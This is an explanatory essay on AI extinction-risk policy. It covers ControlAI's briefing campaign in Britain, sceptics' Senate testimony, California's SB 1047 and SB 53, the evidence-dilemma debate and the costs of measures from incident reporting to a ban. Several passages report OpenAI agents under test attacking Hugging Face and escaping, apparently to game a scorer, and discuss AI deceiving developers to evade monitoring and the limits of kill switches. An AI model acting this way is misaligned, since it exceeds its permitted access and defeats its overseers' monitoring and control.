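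By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. Some signatories were never briefed, so the ratio of signatories to meetings, 78%, isn't the success rate of a briefing. If each meeting had been with a different politician who wasn't yet a supporter, a 48.5% success rate over 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatories, leaving 47 who signed in some other way.

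On the same assumption, the success rate must have risen. If a third of the first 70 signed and nearly half of all 160 did, then about 60% of the last 90 signed. The pitch may have improved, or a longer list of supporters may have made signing feel safer. Some people briefed early may also have signed months later, which would raise the overall share without any change in the briefings.

Both rates come from ControlAI's own records. The later assessment isn't independent either, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI and extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could measure the effect by choosing 200 parliamentarians, inviting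 a random 100 of them to a briefing, and comparing what the invited and uninvited groups later signed, said and voted for.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained about 94 a year with roughly three people working on UK briefings, which is impressive for a subject few parliamentarians knew. But parliamentarians who sign a statement have not voted for a law, and ControlAI's campaign has not yet produced one. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and Britain had a binding climate law within three and a half years of the campaign's launch.

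The statement also commits its signatories to less than a reader might assume. They note that experts have called extinction risk a global priority, but they don't give their own estimates of how likely extinction is. They say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and people who want quite different things can sign it. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, a leading supporter in the Lords, as saying that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence.

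Legislators also hear from the industry, and ministers hear from it far more. According to official records, UK ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but it shows why parliamentary support may not become government policy.

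### From debates to bills

Several debates in the British parliament followed. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, cited a warning from the head of the security service MI5 and asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, from Labour, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. Neither debate could change the law. Nor could an earlier Commons debate, which was held in Westminster Hall, where MPs can't vote on the subject being debated (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

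In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last resort that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. By late summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel was asking the Lords to take up the idea.

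On 8 September he introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government didn't consider the ban the "right approach" but was looking at narrower measures on national security. In a written answer in December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan had accepted for the government that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". So far ministers have mainly relied on the AI Security Institute to gather evidence.

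Sobel's article also shows how a warning can change when a legislator repeats it. He writes, without a "might", that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods "will resist shutdown, self-improve, and self-replicate". He also says that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal information they needed, whereas METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand the scorer. García Martínez is right that legislators need lines they can remember and repeat, which is a reason to state the uncertainty in the line itself. They will probably forget a qualification that comes later.

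Less is known about ControlAI's work in the United States. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. According to lgonza, by May 2026 it had briefed only 18 members, along with staff from more than 90 offices. ControlAI doesn't seem to have published how many of them agreed to support anything. It asks them for a global ban on superintelligence, which is much more than the British statement asks for, so the British success rates are a poor guide to what would happen in Washington.

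### What the sceptics told the Senate

In 2023 the US Senate invited experts to a series of forums on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng urged senators to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a weapon. He argued that governments regulate medical devices and weapons but don't limit the horsepower of motors in general. He therefore opposed rules based on how much computing went into a model, and wanted stricter rules for products that reach more people.

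He also estimated the chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity within 100 years. He gave less than 0.1% to a leading system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% to other AI systems failing to catch it, and less than 1% to it gaining the means. The product is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. If a catastrophe is priced at $100 trillion, as in the earlier example of a safety rule, removing this risk completely would be worth about $100,000 a year. On Ng's figures, almost no law could be justified by the danger of extinction alone.

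Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said that his assumptions were debatable. Giving explicit numbers is useful because critics can see which one to dispute. But the result is very sensitive to those numbers. Making each step ten times as likely gives one in ten thousand, a thousand times Ng's figure. The later numbers also have to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable of wiping out humanity would be unusually good at avoiding detection, and the AI systems meant to catch it might share its faults if developers trained them in the same way. Ng supported his first number by saying that today's systems know people want them to obey the law. But a system can know this without having obedience to the law as a goal, as the paperclip story illustrates.

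His distinction between technology and applications has a more practical weakness. He described a model still being tested in a company's data centre, with no users, as "essentially a piece of math". But OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, and a law that applied only to products, and more strictly to those with more users, would not have covered those agents.

Ng supported some regulation. He asked the Senate to give government agencies more money to estimate AI risks, and to make large platforms share information with officials, researchers and journalists. He thought this would reveal harms that the companies might not know about.

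Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the think tank ITIF, objected to the phrase "God-like AI", popularised by the investor Ian Hogarth, because religious language polarises the debate and crowds out practical discussion. She compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had a good answer to that fear, since cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. We have no such evidence about superintelligence, so the comparison shows that frightening stories can be wrong but gives no reason to think this one is.

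Omaar conceded that policymakers can't know which experts are right. She proposed an institute, like the one that searches for extraterrestrial life, to define general AI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it. This is close to agreeing in advance on what signal should prompt action. But AI companies would take part voluntarily, so the institute might never get to examine a general AI that one of them built.

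Senators were still hearing opposing forecasts three years later. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee he guessed there was a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He worked on forecasting at OpenAI before resigning, and now runs the AI Futures Project. A senator may have to vote without being able to settle the disagreement between him and Ng.

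### From "little impact" to SB 1047

In October 2016, the Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the concerns were justified, and did not claim that they were mistaken. In either case, the report recommended that the government address present problems of safety, security and privacy and fund long-term research.

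This position was reasonable when there were no systems that a stricter law could usefully apply to. But the argument works only while both possibilities call for the same policies. In 2026, a legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and one who thinks it could kill everyone might both vote to require incident reports, but they wouldn't both vote for a ban.

The question of whether it is too early to legislate became a dispute over a specific bill in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules if their models caused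 severe harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. Ng, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Opponents said that it was aimed at hypothetical dangers, that a model's size was a poor guide to its risk, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The last objection was the strongest, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The companies' opposition fits poorly with the theory that they warn of extinction to get regulated, since the bill would have applied mainly to them.

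Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but not because he thought it was too early to act. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous, that the bill ignored how people used a model, and that rules should follow from evidence about how AI is developing.

He then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, for advice. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder law that draws on their work. It makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Waiting a year produced a law that more people could accept, but that law dropped the requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down, both of which would have been relevant to the attack on Hugging Face.

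### Evidence-based policy and the evidence dilemma

Li also argued for *evidence-based AI policy* in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), written with Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and others. They think governments should base AI rules on a scientific understanding of the risks and of what reduces them. They want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. A chatbot that describes a poison adds little marginal risk if library books already describe it. This test is sensible for misuse but helps less with loss of control, because no earlier technology could plan its own escape, so there is almost no existing risk to compare against.

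In their reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to publish. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, so a government that acts only on measured harms will miss the rest. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

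The tobacco comparison shows how companies can abuse the demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is unreasonable here. By the mid-1960s, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, and people outside the companies say so too.

A better argument in the same paper is that some rules would produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules, among them registering models, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A legislator who says "we don't know enough yet" therefore has a reason to vote for these rules. Bommasani and colleagues also want companies to disclose more and governments to monitor harms, so the two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about what to do when the evidence is incomplete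 and a rule would restrict what companies can build.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and many governments backed, described this problem in January 2025 as the *evidence dilemma*. If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may turn out useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden improvement in AI may leave no time to reduce the risk.

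The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can set up early warning systems that trigger particular measures when new evidence appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. The first needs someone to collect the evidence and a government that will take the promised measures when they are triggered. The second moves the burden of proof to the companies, which may be fair because they know most about their systems, but the requirement becomes a ban if nobody can meet the standard.

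### What each measure costs if the worry is wrong

The dilemma is much milder for measures that are inexpensive and that a government can easily undo.

| Measure | Cost if the worry is wrong | Benefit if the worry is right | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Paperwork, possible leaks of trade secrets | Governments and other companies learn from near misses | Law in California; New York's law starts in January 2027; proposed in Congress |
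| Whistleblower protection | Some unfounded complaints | Employees can report what a company hides | Law in California; may have wide support in Congress |
| Independent audits | Fees, delays to new models | An outsider checks the company's claims | Voluntary in the September accord; proposed in Congress |
| Emergency shutdown powers | An official may cut off useful services by mistake | Could stop an attack if someone notices it in time | Proposed in Britain and the US |
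| Approval before release | Longer delays, fewer small competitors | Keeps some faulty models off the market | Part of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Pause on advanced development | Later medicines and other benefits | More time to prepare | Part of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Ban on superintelligence | Everything a safe superintelligence could have done, plus enforcement | Prevents the danger if other countries comply | Bills in Britain and the US, both unlikely to pass |

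Incident reporting is the easiest measure to justify, because it also helps with ordinary security failures. But a reporting rule can still leave out incidents it was meant to cover. As signed in 2025, California's SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack. Sceptics can fairly cite this as an example of what happens when people write rules before they know what the accidents look like. A legislature can now correct the definition, which is much easier than creating a reporting system from nothing.

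Audits cost more and depend on access. For example, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack couldn't examine how the agents had first escaped. A law could give auditors the right to examine such evidence. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the accord Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September relies on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement to avoid an embarrassing audit.

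A kill switch may not prevent loss of control because, as Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, people may not realise in time that they should use it. A mistaken shutdown could also be dangerous, because hospitals and banks run their software in the same data centres as AI systems. A British minister can switch off only what is in Britain, and Berger says the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. An American law requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their own systems would reach more of the systems that matter.

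The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is among the more burdensome proposals. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. If the alignment concern is wrong, such a law would delay or prevent useful inventions for no benefit. It would also require close monitoring of computing, and governments could use that monitoring for other purposes.

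Advocates of a ban reply that less restrictive measures don't prevent the worst outcome. A company could report every incident, pass its audits and still build something that nobody can control. Their argument is strongest for someone who thinks that outcome is likely and irreversible. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, adds that a ban should be negotiable because no state has an interest in a technology that no one can control (Browne, 2026). But governments would have to agree that they couldn't control it, and one that believed it could would have a strong reason to cheat.

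A ban also has to define what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that the leading models of 2026 already do that. The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around human authorities. This definition is closer to the actual worry, but a developer may not know whether a system meets it until the system exists.

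Britain has successfully banned something before it was possible. In 1984 a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Scientists couldn't get close to the limit until 2016, so for 26 years the rule held back almost no research. This is a good precedent for legislating early. But days are easy to count, and there is no agreed measure of how close a system is to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would work more like the embryo rule if it used a limit that inspectors could measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, though it would then face the same objection as SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to danger.

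None of the American proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. According to WPXI, Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws like California's. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

The Democrats won the November elections with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to survive a veto by Trump. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and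 kill switches could get that many votes. Someone who briefs a legislator in 2027 can therefore ask for one of these measures with some hope that it will become law, or ask for a ban mainly to change what legislators are willing to discuss.
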